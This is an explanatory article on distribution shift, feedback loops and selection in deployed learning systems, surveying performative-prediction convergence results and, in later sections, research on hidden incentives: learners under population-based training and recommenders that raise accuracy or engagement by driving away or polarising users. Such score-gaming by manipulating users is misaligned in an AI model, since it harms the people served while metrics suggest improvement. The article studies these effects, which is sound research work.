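# Distribution shift, feedback loops and selection in deployed learning systems

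## How a deployed system changes the data it learns from

A machine learning system fits a model to past examples and applies it to new cases. A bank might use one to estimate which applicants will repay a loan, a hospital to estimate which patients will come back soon after discharge, and a video platform to estimate how long a visitor will watch a clip. The standard method assumes that new cases come from the same population as the old ones, in the same proportions and under the same rules. This assumption often fails in use. Distribution shift is a change over time in the data a system receives, compared with the data it was trained on.

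A deployed system causes some of the change in the data it learns from, though some would happen anyway. People act on the system's predictions and recommendations, and records of what they do become training data for the next version. Operators also run several versions, keep those that score well and build new ones from them. Researchers disagree about whether these processes together produce effects nobody designed, and about how bad such effects could get.

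### Who arrives, and what the inputs mean

X stands for a model's inputs (a patient's age, symptoms and history) and Y for the outcome it has to predict (readmission or not). In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes, but the probability of an outcome given the inputs, P(Y|X), does not. In concept shift, P(Y|X) changes, so the same inputs now lead to different outcomes. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) takes its definitions from a 2012 review by Moreno-Torres and co-authors, which also defines prior probability shift, where the proportions of the outcomes change but the distribution of inputs for each outcome does not.

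Hospital prediction systems can cause both common kinds of shift, covariate shift and concept shift. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works on predictions that influence what they predict, describes a triage system that alters the pattern of patient arrivals. This is covariate shift because the relation between symptoms and illness stays the same. A readmission model produces concept shift if a high-risk score prompts a follow-up visit that keeps the patient well, because patients with a profile that used to lead to readmission no longer come back.

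The right repair depends on which kind of shift has occurred. A correct rule remains correct for each case after covariate shift, though its average score may change considerably, whereas concept shift makes the rule out of date. Operators often cannot tell at once which has happened, because outcomes arrive late or never, so they commonly monitor the inputs. But Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* that a change in the inputs does not show how the model's performance has changed. A fault in the software that prepares the inputs can produce the same shift even when the population has not changed.

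### External and induced shift

External shift is distribution shift that would have happened without the system. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, give the example of a crash-prediction model trained on summer data and then used on snowy roads. Induced shift, which they call auto-induced distributional shift, is caused by the system's own outputs.

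Real data usually mix the two. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, model the data at time t as a weighted sum, which in slightly changed notation reads

D_t(θ) = (1 − w_t) · D(θ) + w_t · P_t

Here θ is the deployed model, D(θ) is the data that people produce in response to it, P_t is the data that would have arrived regardless, and w_t, between 0 and 1, is the weight of P_t in the mixture. The model causes all of the shift when w_t = 0 and none of it when w_t = 1. The operator observes only the mixture. For example, the patients in a waiting room can be older because the population is ageing or because a triage system sends younger patients elsewhere.

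Induced shift can be what the designers wanted. When a collision warning makes a driver brake, it prevents the crash it predicted, and that crash never enters the record. Krueger and colleagues consider this shift desirable because it serves the goal of fewer collisions. They worry about shift that raises the score in a way nobody intended. The dispute is therefore about unintended effects, particularly side effects, which are effects on users or surroundings that the performance measure does not count.

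Care that helps patients can still mislead a model trained on their outcomes. Krueger and colleagues cite a 2015 finding by Caruana and co-authors that asthma patients had a lower predicted risk from pneumonia because they had received more aggressive care. If a hospital treated these patients less aggressively because of their low scores, it would remove the care that made the scores low.

### A score that rises because users leave

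In a hypothetical service, the model is right for 95% of users in group A and 70% of users in group B. These rates stay fixed, and only the set of users changes.

| Situation | A users | B users | Users who get a right answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 90 | 10 | 85.5 + 7 = 92.5 | 92.5% |
| More B users in the mix | 60 | 40 | 57 + 28 = 85 | 85% |
| Half of the original B users leave | 90 | 5 | 85.5 + 3.5 = 89 | 93.7% |
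| All of the original B users leave | 90 | 0 | 85.5 | 95% |

The shift in the second row could have an external cause, such as the service opening in a new country. Accuracy drops by 7.5 points although the model treats every user as before. In the last two rows the shift is induced, because B users get poor answers and leave. Their departure raises accuracy to 95%, and a manager who looked only at that figure would think the product had improved, but the number of people who get a right answer has fallen from 92.5 to 85.5.

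Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, describe how this could happen to voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa, which serve native speakers much better than others. Non-native speakers stop using the product, so new recordings come only from native speakers, and the next model may be even worse for the people who left. They also simulated a platform of 1,000 users, with 496 in a group that was keen on the recommended item (average interest 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1) and 504 in a group that was not (0.3). Users left if they got no recommendation, and a newcomer's chance of belonging to each group equalled that group's current share of users. After 10,000 steps the second group had shrunk to 89, and it stayed there. Because the simulation was set up so that unserved users leave, it doesn't estimate how often real platforms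 lose people, but it shows how unequal two groups of nearly the same size can become when departures also affect who arrives.

### The retraining cycle and where it closes

Operators usually respond to any of these problems by retraining, which means fitting a new model to data gathered while the old one was in use, then deploying the new model. A feedback loop is a cycle in which a system's outputs change the data used to train or evaluate later versions.

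*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) describes a platform that predicts how long visitors will watch each video and displays the videos with long predicted times more prominently. Prominence affects how long people watch, so recorded watch time reflects both the quality of the video and the earlier prediction. The feedback strength, b, is the share of the prediction that is carried into the outcome, with 0 meaning none of it and 1 meaning all of it. It can also be negative, as when drivers jam the road that a traffic app recommends. Fybish and Susnjak discuss a more serious kind of self-fulfilling prediction, made by models that forecast a patient's death. A high score can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies.

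Pagan and colleagues reviewed 24 papers and classified examples of feedback loops by which part of the process a decision feeds back into. Every type occurs in lending.

| Where the loop closes | What a lending decision can change |
|---|---|
| Who turns up | People from a group with many refusals stop applying |
| The person | A loan, or a refusal, alters someone's real ability to repay |
| The recorded features | Repayment raises the credit score and default lowers it, even if the person's real ability to repay is the same |
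| The outcome | A high-risk score brings a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely |
| The training sample | The lender learns about repayment only from people who got a loan |

A deployed system can change its data even when the world stays the same, because its decisions affect which outcomes are recorded. Hiring software gets no evidence about the skills of candidates the firm rejected, and predictive policing software records crime only where officers patrol. According to *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), the effect is immediate when a decision changes the outcome and delayed when it changes who applies. A short trial might therefore detect the damage from a high interest rate but miss the applicants who stay away the next year. People also respond deliberately. For example, some loan applicants open extra credit lines, which improves their recorded features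 but not their ability to repay.

Feedback loops are not inherently harmful. In another of Pagan and colleagues' simulations, the recommender initially underestimated one group's interest by 0.2, but users' clicks on its recommendations corrected the records, and the error had almost disappeared after 50,000 steps. When they assumed instead that recommendations change what users like, interests polarised. They therefore put less weight on whether feedback is "positive" or "negative" than on whether the system reaches a stable state and whether that state is desirable.

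### Selection among versions

Retraining changes one model over time, but operators usually have several versions to choose from. A variant is one of several versions of a model, setting, prompt or strategy that someone can keep, copy or drop. Selection occurs when some variants become more common because people or programs keep or copy them more often than others.

The conditions for selection come from biology. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three principles: individuals vary, different types survive and reproduce at different rates, and the difference passes from parents to offspring. He stressed that inheritance can be cultural as well as genetic, and that selection doesn't require competition for scarce resources. Two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in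 *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, reworded the inheritance principle so that it requires parents to pass on the trait but not their reproductive success. If tall individuals have more offspring and height is heritable, the next generation will be taller even if height brings no further advantage. Offspring also need only be more like their parents than a random pair from the two generations would be.

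Some training methods meet these conditions almost exactly. Population-based training, which Krueger and colleagues used in their experiments, runs many learners in parallel. At intervals, it replaces the worst-scoring 20% with copies from the best 20%, then randomly changes every learner's settings.

An A/B test resembles natural selection more loosely. The operator gives two variants to random groups of users, then gives the better-scoring one to everyone, so there is variation and the winner spreads. A single test is still closer to culling. Godfrey-Smith treats culling as part of natural selection but largely agrees that it is not enough for it. There is inheritance when the winner becomes the starting point for the next test.

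AI systems also inherit traits on a larger scale, through model releases and imitation. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, observes that developers can build new systems by modifying old ones, and that even when they train from scratch they reuse architectures, datasets and training environments that worked before. Companies also copy their rivals. In his examples, competitors copied TikTok's short clips, and Microsoft replaced Internet Explorer with a browser that shares its underlying technology with Google's Chrome. Software therefore meets the conditions for selection to act on it, but these conditions alone don't establish how strongly selection acts compared with deliberate design.

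Selection and induced shift can work together. Suppose the invented service tests two designs that both answer correctly 95% of the time for group A and 70% for group B, but one has a tedious correction screen that drives B users away. After some months, the design with the tedious screen scores 95% and the other scores 92.5%, so the operator keeps the tedious one. Nobody intended to lose group B, and this can happen without the software having that as a goal. If the operator had counted right answers per 100 original users, the other design would have scored higher, 92.5 to 85.5.

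### Four views

Hardt argues that, under suitable conditions, repeated retraining settles at a stable point, where retraining a model on the data it produces leaves it unchanged. Krueger and colleagues argue that a new training method can expose a hidden incentive, so that learners start to score better by changing their users. A hidden incentive is a way to score better that exists but that the current training method does not lead the learner to use. Hendrycks argues that selection favours whatever traits spread, including those that harm people. Others disagree, arguing that people breed AI systems much as they breed dogs, and that this keeps selection from becoming dangerous.

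Whether a feedback loop settles depends on the strength of the feedback and on how much of the outcome is independent of the model. A loop can also settle in a bad state, as the simulated platform did. Whether learners benefit from changing their users depends on whether training or testing rewards the later effects of earlier outputs. Hendrycks and his critics disagree about whether copying is determined by people's choices (the breeder scenario) or by success in an open environment (the ecosystem scenario). Biology does not resolve this disagreement because, as Godfrey-Smith notes, the line between natural and artificial selection has no theoretical importance in the field. The answer depends on how much control operators have over what spreads, and on whether the scores they use to choose reflect the effects on users at all.

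## The view that retraining loops settle

Performative prediction is the study of models whose predictions influence the outcomes they predict. Its founders think a feedback loop settles with retraining. Each new model accounts for how people reacted to the last one, the changes shrink from round to round, and eventually retraining produces the same model again. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues proved in *Performative Prediction* (2020) that this happens when people's reactions are weak enough. Hardt, Farina and Perdomo have since extended the result to much stronger reactions.

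The procedure they study, repeated risk minimisation, is retraining in which each new model has the lowest average loss on the data gathered under the last one. Loss is a measure of error, such as the squared difference between prediction and outcome. If D(θ) again stands for the data that people produce in response to model θ,

θ_next = the θ with the lowest average loss on D(θ_now)

### Stable models and best models

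A stable point has the lowest loss on the data that it produces itself. An operator who compares it with other models on those data will find nothing better and has no reason to change it. But another model would have produced other data if the operator had deployed it. Perdomo and colleagues therefore define a second target, the performative optimum, which is the best model once its own influence counts:

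- θ_S is stable if no θ has a lower average loss on D(θ_S).
- θ_O is optimal if no θ has a lower average loss on its own data, D(θ).

They illustrate the difference between a stable model and an optimal one with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. Suppose the forecast probability of heads is 0.5 + θ and the true probability is 0.7 + 0.2θ. At θ = 0.25 both equal 0.75, so the model is stable and retraining doesn't change it. The optimum is at θ = 0.33, where the forecast of 0.83 is almost seven percentage points too high. Its expected squared error is still slightly lower than the stable model's (0.183 against 0.188), because the higher forecast makes heads more likely and a more lopsided coin is easier to predict.

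The optimal model does better here by changing the outcome. Retraining does not optimise for that gain, because it takes the latest data as fixed and finds the best fit to them. This supports the view that retraining is benign, but it also means that retraining can miss a better model.

### The convergence condition

The 2020 theorem uses three quantities. Sensitivity, E, limits how far the data distribution moves when the model's parameters change by one unit. Perdomo and colleagues measure this movement by the earth mover's distance, the least average distance the data points would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Smoothness, L, limits how fast the slope of the loss changes as the data or the parameters change. Curvature, G, describes how sharply the loss rises on either side of its minimum. A loss with G above zero is strongly convex, meaning it is shaped like a bowl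 with no flat stretch at the bottom.

If E·L/G is below 1, retraining converges to a single stable point from any starting model. To see why, take two different models and retrain each of them once. With R(θ) for the model that retraining returns,

distance between R(θ) and R(θ′) ≤ (E·L/G) × distance between θ and θ′

If one of the two models is at the stable point, retraining leaves it there, so the other moves closer to it every round. When E·L/G is 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance to about a thousandth of its original size. When it is 0.9, the same reduction can take 66 rounds.

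A lending example in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) shows what sensitivity means in practice. A bank lends to everyone whose credit score is above a cutoff, and a loan changes the borrower's chance of default. If the bank moves the cutoff slightly, it affects only the applicants whose decision flips. Sensitivity is therefore at most the effect of a loan on default multiplied by the density of applicants near the cutoff. Mahrous and Di Pietro also ask how much data an operator needs to attach reliable error ranges to predictions at the stable point, though they use a different distance between distributions. The requirement grows in proportion to 1/(1 − E)², so even a loop that is sure to settle can need much more data. At a sensitivity of 0.5 it needs 4 times the amount needed at zero sensitivity, and at 0.9 it needs 100 times. At a sensitivity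 of 1 or more, no method can guarantee informative ranges in every case.

Perdomo and colleagues also showed that each assumption is necessary for a general guarantee:

- **Limited sensitivity.** Suppose the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least one half, and 1 whenever it is lower. Retraining then alternates between 1 and 0 forever, and no stable point exists. Even when reactions are gradual, retraining can fail once E reaches G/L.
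- **Curvature.** With a loss that is a straight line in the model's parameter, the best model always lies at one end of the permitted range. A tiny reaction from the public can then make retraining jump from one end to the other and back.
- **Smoothness.** If the slope of the loss can change abruptly, a small shift in the data can move the best model a long way.

A loop that breaks one of these conditions may still settle. Perdomo and colleagues simulated a lender using 18,357 real credit records. Applicants could adjust three of ten features, including their number of open credit lines. The researchers also tested a form of retraining that takes only one small step towards lower loss each round. It converged when sensitivity was small, although none of the runs met the theoretical condition for convergence, and it diverged when sensitivity was large.

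Outside influences on the data make convergence easier in one respect. In the mixture model that Lee and Zrnic use, only the part of the data that responds to the model feeds back, so the condition becomes (1 − w)·E·L/G < 1, where w is the smallest share of external data in any round. If at least half the data would have arrived regardless of the model, the condition allows twice the sensitivity. But the stable point can move between rounds, and large external shifts can move it far.

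### Hardt's stable signal

The 2020 condition covers only weak influence, but a large platform may strongly influence what people watch or click. Hardt considers this case in his July 2026 paper. He assumes that some part of the outcome, which he calls the stable signal, doesn't depend on the model. In his video example, the stable signal is the video's quality.

In slightly changed notation, the average outcome is q + b × prediction, where q is the stable signal and b the feedback strength. At each round the operator minimises squared error plus a penalty of d times the squared prediction. Such a penalty on large values is a form of regularisation, which engineers normally use to stop a model from fitting noise. The best prediction is then the average outcome divided by 1 + d, so

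next model = (q + b × current model) / (1 + d)

The table follows this rule for one item with q = 1, starting from a prediction of 0.

| Round | b = 0.5, d = 0 | b = 1.5, d = 0 | b = 1.5, d = 1 | b = −0.5, d = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.875 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 4.75 | 1.156 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 1.875 | 8.125 | 1.367 | 0.625 |
| Settles at | 2 | never | 2 | 0.667 |

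The distance to the resting point is multiplied by b/(1 + d) each round, so the loop settles if b lies between −(1 + d) and 1 + d. The resting point is q/(1 + d − b). With b = 1.5 and no penalty, each round adds more than the last and the predictions grow without limit. A penalty of d = 1 reduces the factor to 0.75, and the same loop settles. An operator can therefore make a loop of any strength settle by using regularisation with a large enough d. In the last column, where feedback is negative, as with a traffic app, the predictions overshoot and swing back before they settle.

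Two of the columns end at 2, but only one of the two models is accurate. With b = 0.5 and no penalty, a prediction of 2 produces an outcome of 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, as predicted. With b = 1.5 and d = 1, a prediction of 2 produces an outcome of 1 + 1.5 × 2 = 4. The penalty stops the growth by making the model predict half of what people will watch. This is consistent with Hardt's claim that retraining recovers the ranking of items by their stable signal, not the signal's absolute size.

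An operator can also calculate b from any three successive models, even if the loop is diverging. In the column with b = 1.5 and no penalty, the predictions rise by 1.5 from round 1 to round 2 and by 2.25 from round 2 to round 3, which gives b = 2.25/1.5 = 1.5. With a penalty, the operator multiplies this ratio by 1 + d. The operator can then calculate q as 2.5 − 1.5 × 1 = 1. Under these assumptions, two rounds of retraining after the starting model are enough to separate quality from the platform's own influence.

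When only the ranking matters, Hardt offers normalisation as an alternative to the penalty. After each round, the operator rescales all the scores together to a fixed overall size, so they cannot grow. If b is positive and the same for every item, the scores then turn towards the stable signal however strong the feedback is, unless they started out exactly opposed to it. This is slow if the signal is weak. If a click depends 90% on the platform's ranking and 10% on quality, the bound on the remaining error (a function of the angle between the scores and the signal) falls by a tenth per round, so it takes about 22 rounds to fall to a tenth of its initial value.

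Hardt's proofs hold for any change in the distribution of inputs, provided that no input disappears altogether, and they cover some nonlinear responses as well as linear ones. He applies the same reasoning to language models trained partly on text from earlier models, where a steady supply of human text corresponds to q.

### Abrupt reactions and mixtures of models

Many institutions act when a prediction crosses a threshold, and the outcome jumps at that threshold. For instance, public schools in Wisconsin give extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cutoff, and a 2025 study by Perdomo and co-authors found a jump in graduation at that cutoff. A small change in the model can move a pupil across the cutoff, which violates the 2020 condition. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) avoids the condition by letting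 the operator use several models instead of one.

Their result relies on no-regret algorithms, a standard idea from online learning. In online learning, an algorithm chooses a model each round and then receives that model's loss. Its regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the single model that would have done best on the same data. An algorithm is no-regret if its average regret per round goes to zero, whatever data arrive. Retraining on all past data is no-regret if the loss is strongly convex, and gradient descent (many small steps towards lower loss) is no-regret even if the loss is only convex.

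Suppose the operator runs a no-regret algorithm for T rounds, keeps all T models and picks one at random for each new case. Farina and Perdomo prove that this mixture is stable up to an error of regret/T, meaning that no single model would have done better by more than that margin on the data the mixture produces. They need no assumption about how people respond to predictions, because the no-regret guarantee holds even against an adversary who picks the worst possible data after seeing the model, and people's responses can't be worse than that.

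This makes the loop that alternated between 0 and 1 manageable. If the operator starts from 1 and trains on all past outcomes instead of only the latest, the predictions run 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2 and approach 1/2, which in this case is also the performative optimum. In the school example, a pupil's score would depend on which model the draw assigned to her, so two pupils with the same record could receive different scores. The mixture is stable on average across pupils, but a school might find it hard to explain the difference in scores to a parent.

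The theorem also covers platforms that influence one another. Earlier guarantees held only if a combined measure of all the platforms' influence stayed below 1, which gets harder with each additional platform. Farina and Perdomo require only that every platform use a no-regret algorithm. They also extend the result to data that depend on the whole history of past models, such as when a listener's taste depends on years of playlists. In that case the models may never stop changing, and the guarantee is only that no fixed model would have had a noticeably lower average loss on the data that actually arrived.

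All of this can take many deployments. In *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction*, Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues distinguished updating a model's parameters, which does not affect the public, from deploying the new version, which shifts the data. A platform may collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but release a new model a few dozen times a year. For convex losses, the no-regret bound shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of rounds, so one more decimal place of accuracy can require a hundred times as many deployments.

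In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (September 2026), Farina and Perdomo sharply reduced the number of deployments needed. Their procedure deploys a model, measures the direction in which the loss falls on the resulting data, and uses that direction to rule out part of the space of possible models. After enough rounds, it computes a mixture that specifies how often to use each model it tried, which requires no further deployments. The number of deployments grows roughly as k × log(1/error), where k is the number of parameters, and in the worst case no method can do much better at high accuracy. If E·L/G is at most 1, the operator can replace the mixture with a single model by averaging the parameters.

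For 10 parameters and an error of 0.001, the formula gives about 70 deployments, ignoring constants and smaller factors. That would take roughly two years at 36 releases a year. A model with a million parameters would need millions of deployments by the same formula, so the method suits small scoring rules much better than modern recommender systems.

### A settled loop can still be wrong

The main objection to this research, which comes partly from inside the field, is that a loop may settle somewhere bad. For example, suppose two videos have equal quality, q = 1, and no penalty. Extra prominence helps the first a little (b = 0.5) and the second a lot (b = 0.8), perhaps because the second has a more tempting thumbnail. Their predictions settle at 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 and 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5. Both predictions are accurate, and further retraining won't change them, but the platform ranks the second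 video far above the first even though their quality is equal. If the first video had a quality of 2, its prediction would settle at 4 and it would still rank lower.

Hardt acknowledges that unequal feedback distorts the stable point, but replies that the operator can correct for it item by item. The predictions for the more clickable video run 1, 1.8, 2.44, and the ratio of the two increases is 0.64/0.8 = 0.8. The video's quality is therefore 1.8 − 0.8 × 1 = 1, the same as the other's, and the operator can rank by quality instead of by prediction. A larger penalty also brings the two predictions closer together. With d = 9, they settle at 0.105 and 0.109, though both are about a tenth of the actual watch time.

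The correction only works if q and b stay constant while the operator measures them. Suppose a news event raises the quality of the less clickable video, as viewers see it, from 1 to 1.3 just before the third round. The predictions for that video are then 1, 1.5 and 2.05, and the ratio of the increases is 0.55/0.5 = 1.1. The operator would wrongly conclude that the loop will not settle, even though b = 0.5. Hardt notes that the ratio no longer identifies b when conditions drift, unless one knows more about the drift.

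Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, raise the more general difficulty that a stable model can be a bad one. They compare it to someone in an echo chamber, who hears only agreement and doesn't learn how reasonable the views are outside it. In their example, which meets all the conditions for convergence, the only stable point is the worst possible model. In one version, E·L/G = 0.75, so each round multiplies the parameter θ by 0.75 and it approaches 0. The loss on the model's own data is −0.25θ², where lower is better. Starting from θ = 1, the loss rises from −0.25 to −0.14 to −0.08 and approaches 0, its highest possible value. The loss rises every round even though each new model is the best one for the previous round's data.

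Perdomo and colleagues showed that stable and optimal models lie close together when sensitivity is low, curvature is high and the loss does not react too strongly to changes in the data. Miller and colleagues found that the bound on this distance is often too loose to rule anything out. They propose that the operator estimate how people respond to different models and then search for the optimum directly. This search is well behaved if E·L/G is at most one half and the data respond regularly enough, and in some simple cases at any sensitivity. Farina and Perdomo accept that stable mixtures can also be the worst choice, and leave open which natural conditions would prevent this.

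The objection still applies when the operator aims for the optimum, because both targets use the operator's own loss. The optimal forecast for the coin was better only because it made the coin more predictable. A platform that minimised its error in the same way could gain by making its users more predictable, and the definition does not include the effect on those users. The theorems cover whether the models will stop changing and how well they will predict, but not side effects.

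### Assumptions a real platform may break

Hardt's regularisation works because smaller predictions have less influence. But many platforms use predictions only to sort items, so shrinking every score by the same factor doesn't change the order, and the top video still comes first whether its score is 9 or 0.9. Normalisation suits rankings better, but it still assumes that watch time rises in proportion to the rescaled score, even though two videos with almost equal scores can get very different places on the page.

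The proofs also hold only if every kind of input keeps arriving. In the hypothetical service that all group B users left, retraining has no data to correct the model's answers for them and would settle on a model that serves only group A. Similarly, if a platform ranks a video so low that nobody sees it, retraining has no data to correct that ranking.

Small changes to a model may also cause large reactions. In *Formalizing questions about feedback loops from model predictions*, a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, Jessica gives the example of staff who decide how to apply a model's advice. If a more accurate version of the model contradicts their expectations, they may stop trusting it and decide everything themselves. The no-regret theorem covers such jumps but requires a convex loss. Farina and Perdomo give an example with a non-convex loss in which every possible mixture misses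 stability by at least 0.25. The losses of neural networks are not convex in their parameters, so the theorem's guarantee does not automatically extend to the models that large platforms use.

Hardt's argument depends most on q, the part of the outcome that the model does not affect. If recommendations gradually change what people like, past models have shaped part of what now looks like quality. An operator who measures q over three rounds would see only slow drift, and could not tell this effect from a change in taste that would have happened anyway.

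## The view that learners come to profit from changing their users

Ordinary retraining misses some gains, such as the lower error that a higher forecast would have brought in the coin example. Krueger and colleagues argue that the training method keeps the learner from making these gains, and that an operator can remove this limit by accident.

Their argument starts from the fact that a performance measure records how well a system scored but not how it did so. A news recommender can predict clicks more accurately because it has learned more about its readers, or because it now has readers whose clicks are easier to predict. Krueger and colleagues regard the second as cheating, but the accuracy figure doesn't distinguish between the two. A training method that searches widely enough for higher scores may therefore find some that depend on changing the readers, even if nobody designed the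 system to do this. An operator could cause this by switching to a stronger training method, without changing the data or the performance measure.

### Present, revealed and pursued incentives

Krueger and colleagues call an incentive present if a behaviour would raise the score. They call it revealed to a learner if that learner, given enough capacity and training, would come to behave that way more often than chance. The learner pursues the incentive if it actually does so. For example, a recommender might not pursue a revealed incentive to drive away unpredictable readers. The recommender may be too small to learn which articles would drive them away, or changing the tastes of the readers who stay may raise the score more.

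Engineers already hide some incentives from models on purpose. For example, they keep test examples out of training so that a model can't get a perfect test score by memorising them.

Training usually hides the incentive to change users because each update reduces error only on current examples. If today's article makes a reader easier to predict tomorrow, the benefit appears in tomorrow's error, and no update links it to today's choice. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards by trial and error, designers control how much future rewards count with a discount factor, γ, the weight of the next step's reward relative to the present one. At γ = 0, only the present reward counts.

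A short-sighted recommender can still change its users as a side effect. Even so, Krueger and colleagues often prefer to hide from the learner the incentive to change users, rather than give it an incentive to keep their preferences fixed, because people also change their minds in response to good arguments and evidence.

### The two unit tests

In programming, a unit test is a small check of one property. Krueger and colleagues designed two unit tests for hidden incentives, both simple enough that a learner would almost certainly pursue an incentive once training revealed it.

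In the prediction test, the learner predicts two random numbers, A and B, at every step. Both average zero, so the best prediction for each is 0. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for B, the environment sets A to exactly 0 at the next step. Suppose both numbers normally have a variance of 1. Predicting 0 for both gives an expected squared error of 1 + 1 = 2 per step. Predicting 0 for A and always slightly more than 0.5 for B gives an error of about 1.25 on B and none on A. The total falls by more than a third, even though the prediction for B is worse.

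The game test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the learner plays against its own previous move. It receives these rewards:

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always gives 0.5 more reward in the current round. Cooperating raises the next round's reward by 1, whatever the learner then does. Always cooperating therefore gives 0 per round, compared with −0.5 for always defecting. A learner with γ = 0 should defect, and it fails the test if it mostly cooperates. Cooperation is the unwanted behaviour because it corresponds to a recommender accepting a worse result now to get easier users later.

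### Copying reveals the incentive

Ordinary training passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which regularly replaces the worst learners with copies of the best. Each learner's own updates were still as short-sighted as before and the rewards were the same, but large populations often failed both tests. Failures were more common with more learners (the game experiments used 10, 100 and 1,000) and with shorter intervals between rounds of copying.

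In the game, each learner's updates still pushed it towards defection. By chance, some learners cooperated more than others, and their earlier cooperation raised their later rewards. The procedure then copied these learners because they scored well. Selection therefore favoured cooperating to raise later rewards, an incentive that did not affect any individual learner's updates.

Copying after several steps can favour behaviour that raises later rewards, but the populations also failed when copying happened after every step. Krueger and colleagues explain that a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the last round too, so it tends to collect the higher rewards. In their example, five learners cooperate and earn 0 until one switches to defection and earns 0.5. The procedure copies it over one of the others. The copy takes over a cooperator's position and also earns 0.5, but the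 original now earns −0.5, so the procedure replaces it with a copy of the new defector. By the reward table, both defectors earn −0.5 in the next round, less than the three cooperators. Defection earns a high reward only straight after cooperation, so defectors lose their advantage as they spread.

The researchers tested each explanation separately. When they replaced the copying step with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that maximised total reward, cooperation appeared only if the total covered more than one step. This supports the time-scale explanation.

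The experiment on the correlation used Q-learning without any copying. Q-learning estimates the value of each action and usually picks the one with the higher estimate. With γ = 0, that value is the average immediate reward. The learner tends to repeat its actions, so defection often follows defection and earns −0.5, while cooperation often follows cooperation and earns 0. This can keep the two estimates close enough for cooperation to persist.

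Three of five Q-learning runs failed, and in those the learner cooperated in about 80% to 90% of rounds. Of 30 runs, including those five, 10 failed. The researchers started all the runs artificially, giving the learner one invented memory of a badly rewarded defection and setting its previous move to cooperation. Without such a start, the learner always learned to defect. The Q-learning results show that a supposedly short-sighted learner can fail without selection, but the evidence from populations is much stronger.

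### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping to remove the reward for changing the environment. They run as many copies of the environment as there are learners and move each learner to the next copy at every step. When a learner cooperates, the benefit then goes to the next learner to arrive in that environment. This raises a competitor's score, so the copying step no longer favours cooperators.

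Context swapping brought the unwanted behaviour close to its level under ordinary training in both tests, and no Q-learning run that used it ended in mostly cooperative play. The main exception was a population of 10 learners with copying after every step, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time. The method assumes that the copies of the environment do not influence one another. If a platform rotated models among groups of users, this assumption would fail when users shared articles or talked across groups.

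### A toy news recommender

In the same paper, Krueger and colleagues applied population-based training to a simulated news service with 10 types of reader and 10 types of article. At each step a reader arrives, the recommender chooses the top article, and the reader clicks on something. Readers' interest in the top article's topic always grows. Their loyalty to the service changes according to how much that article interests them, so some types visit more often. The recommender is a small neural network. The researchers trained 20 networks at a time, in 20 matched trials with and without copying. In the trials with copying, they copied the most accurate networks every 10 steps and made no random changes to the networks' settings.

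Copying produced accurate recommenders sooner. It also made the readership and its interests change faster, and interests changed more overall. Within a few hundred steps, one type of reader usually made up almost the whole audience.

The extra shift appeared only at accuracies above 60%. At lower accuracies, the populations with copying changed their readers less than ordinary training did. Krueger and colleagues conclude that only fairly strong recommenders can exploit the incentive. But it is hard to tell cause from effect in this comparison, because a more uniform audience also makes high accuracy easier to reach.

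Context swapping did not noticeably reduce the shift in this simulation. Krueger and colleagues think it is poorly suited to the simulation because the audiences diverge, so the best recommendation for one may be wrong for another. The main result also depended on the simulation's parameters, and it held when the reader types began in roughly equal numbers and the mix of readers changed faster than their interests.

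### Recommenders that plan ahead

Population-based training is an unusual way to build a recommender. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) objected that Krueger and colleagues had not tested the reinforcement learning methods that platforms were adopting. These methods train a recommender to maximise engagement over a series of recommendations, so later effects on the user count explicitly towards the reward.

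Kasirzadeh and Evans use the term "user tampering" for changes to a user's opinions that increase later engagement. They call it learnable if recommendations can change opinions and changed opinions can increase the reward. A recommender exploits it if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what it would have recommended after the same training in a world where recommendations cannot affect preferences. This definition compares two training processes, so it requires no claim about what the system intends.

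In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, the recommender makes 30 suggestions, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The five simulated users differ in how often they click on each source. The "strong left" user, for example, initially clicks on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the others. When left-wing or right-wing users see articles from the opposing side, they become more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a limit of 75%. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this effect on research by Bail and co-authors into exposure to opposing views on social media.

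Polarising a user can increase total clicks. At the initial rate, 30 left-wing articles would bring an expected 12 clicks from the strong-left user. If 10 right-wing articles were enough to raise that rate to 75%, they would bring one expected click and the next 20 left-wing articles would bring 15, for a total of 16.

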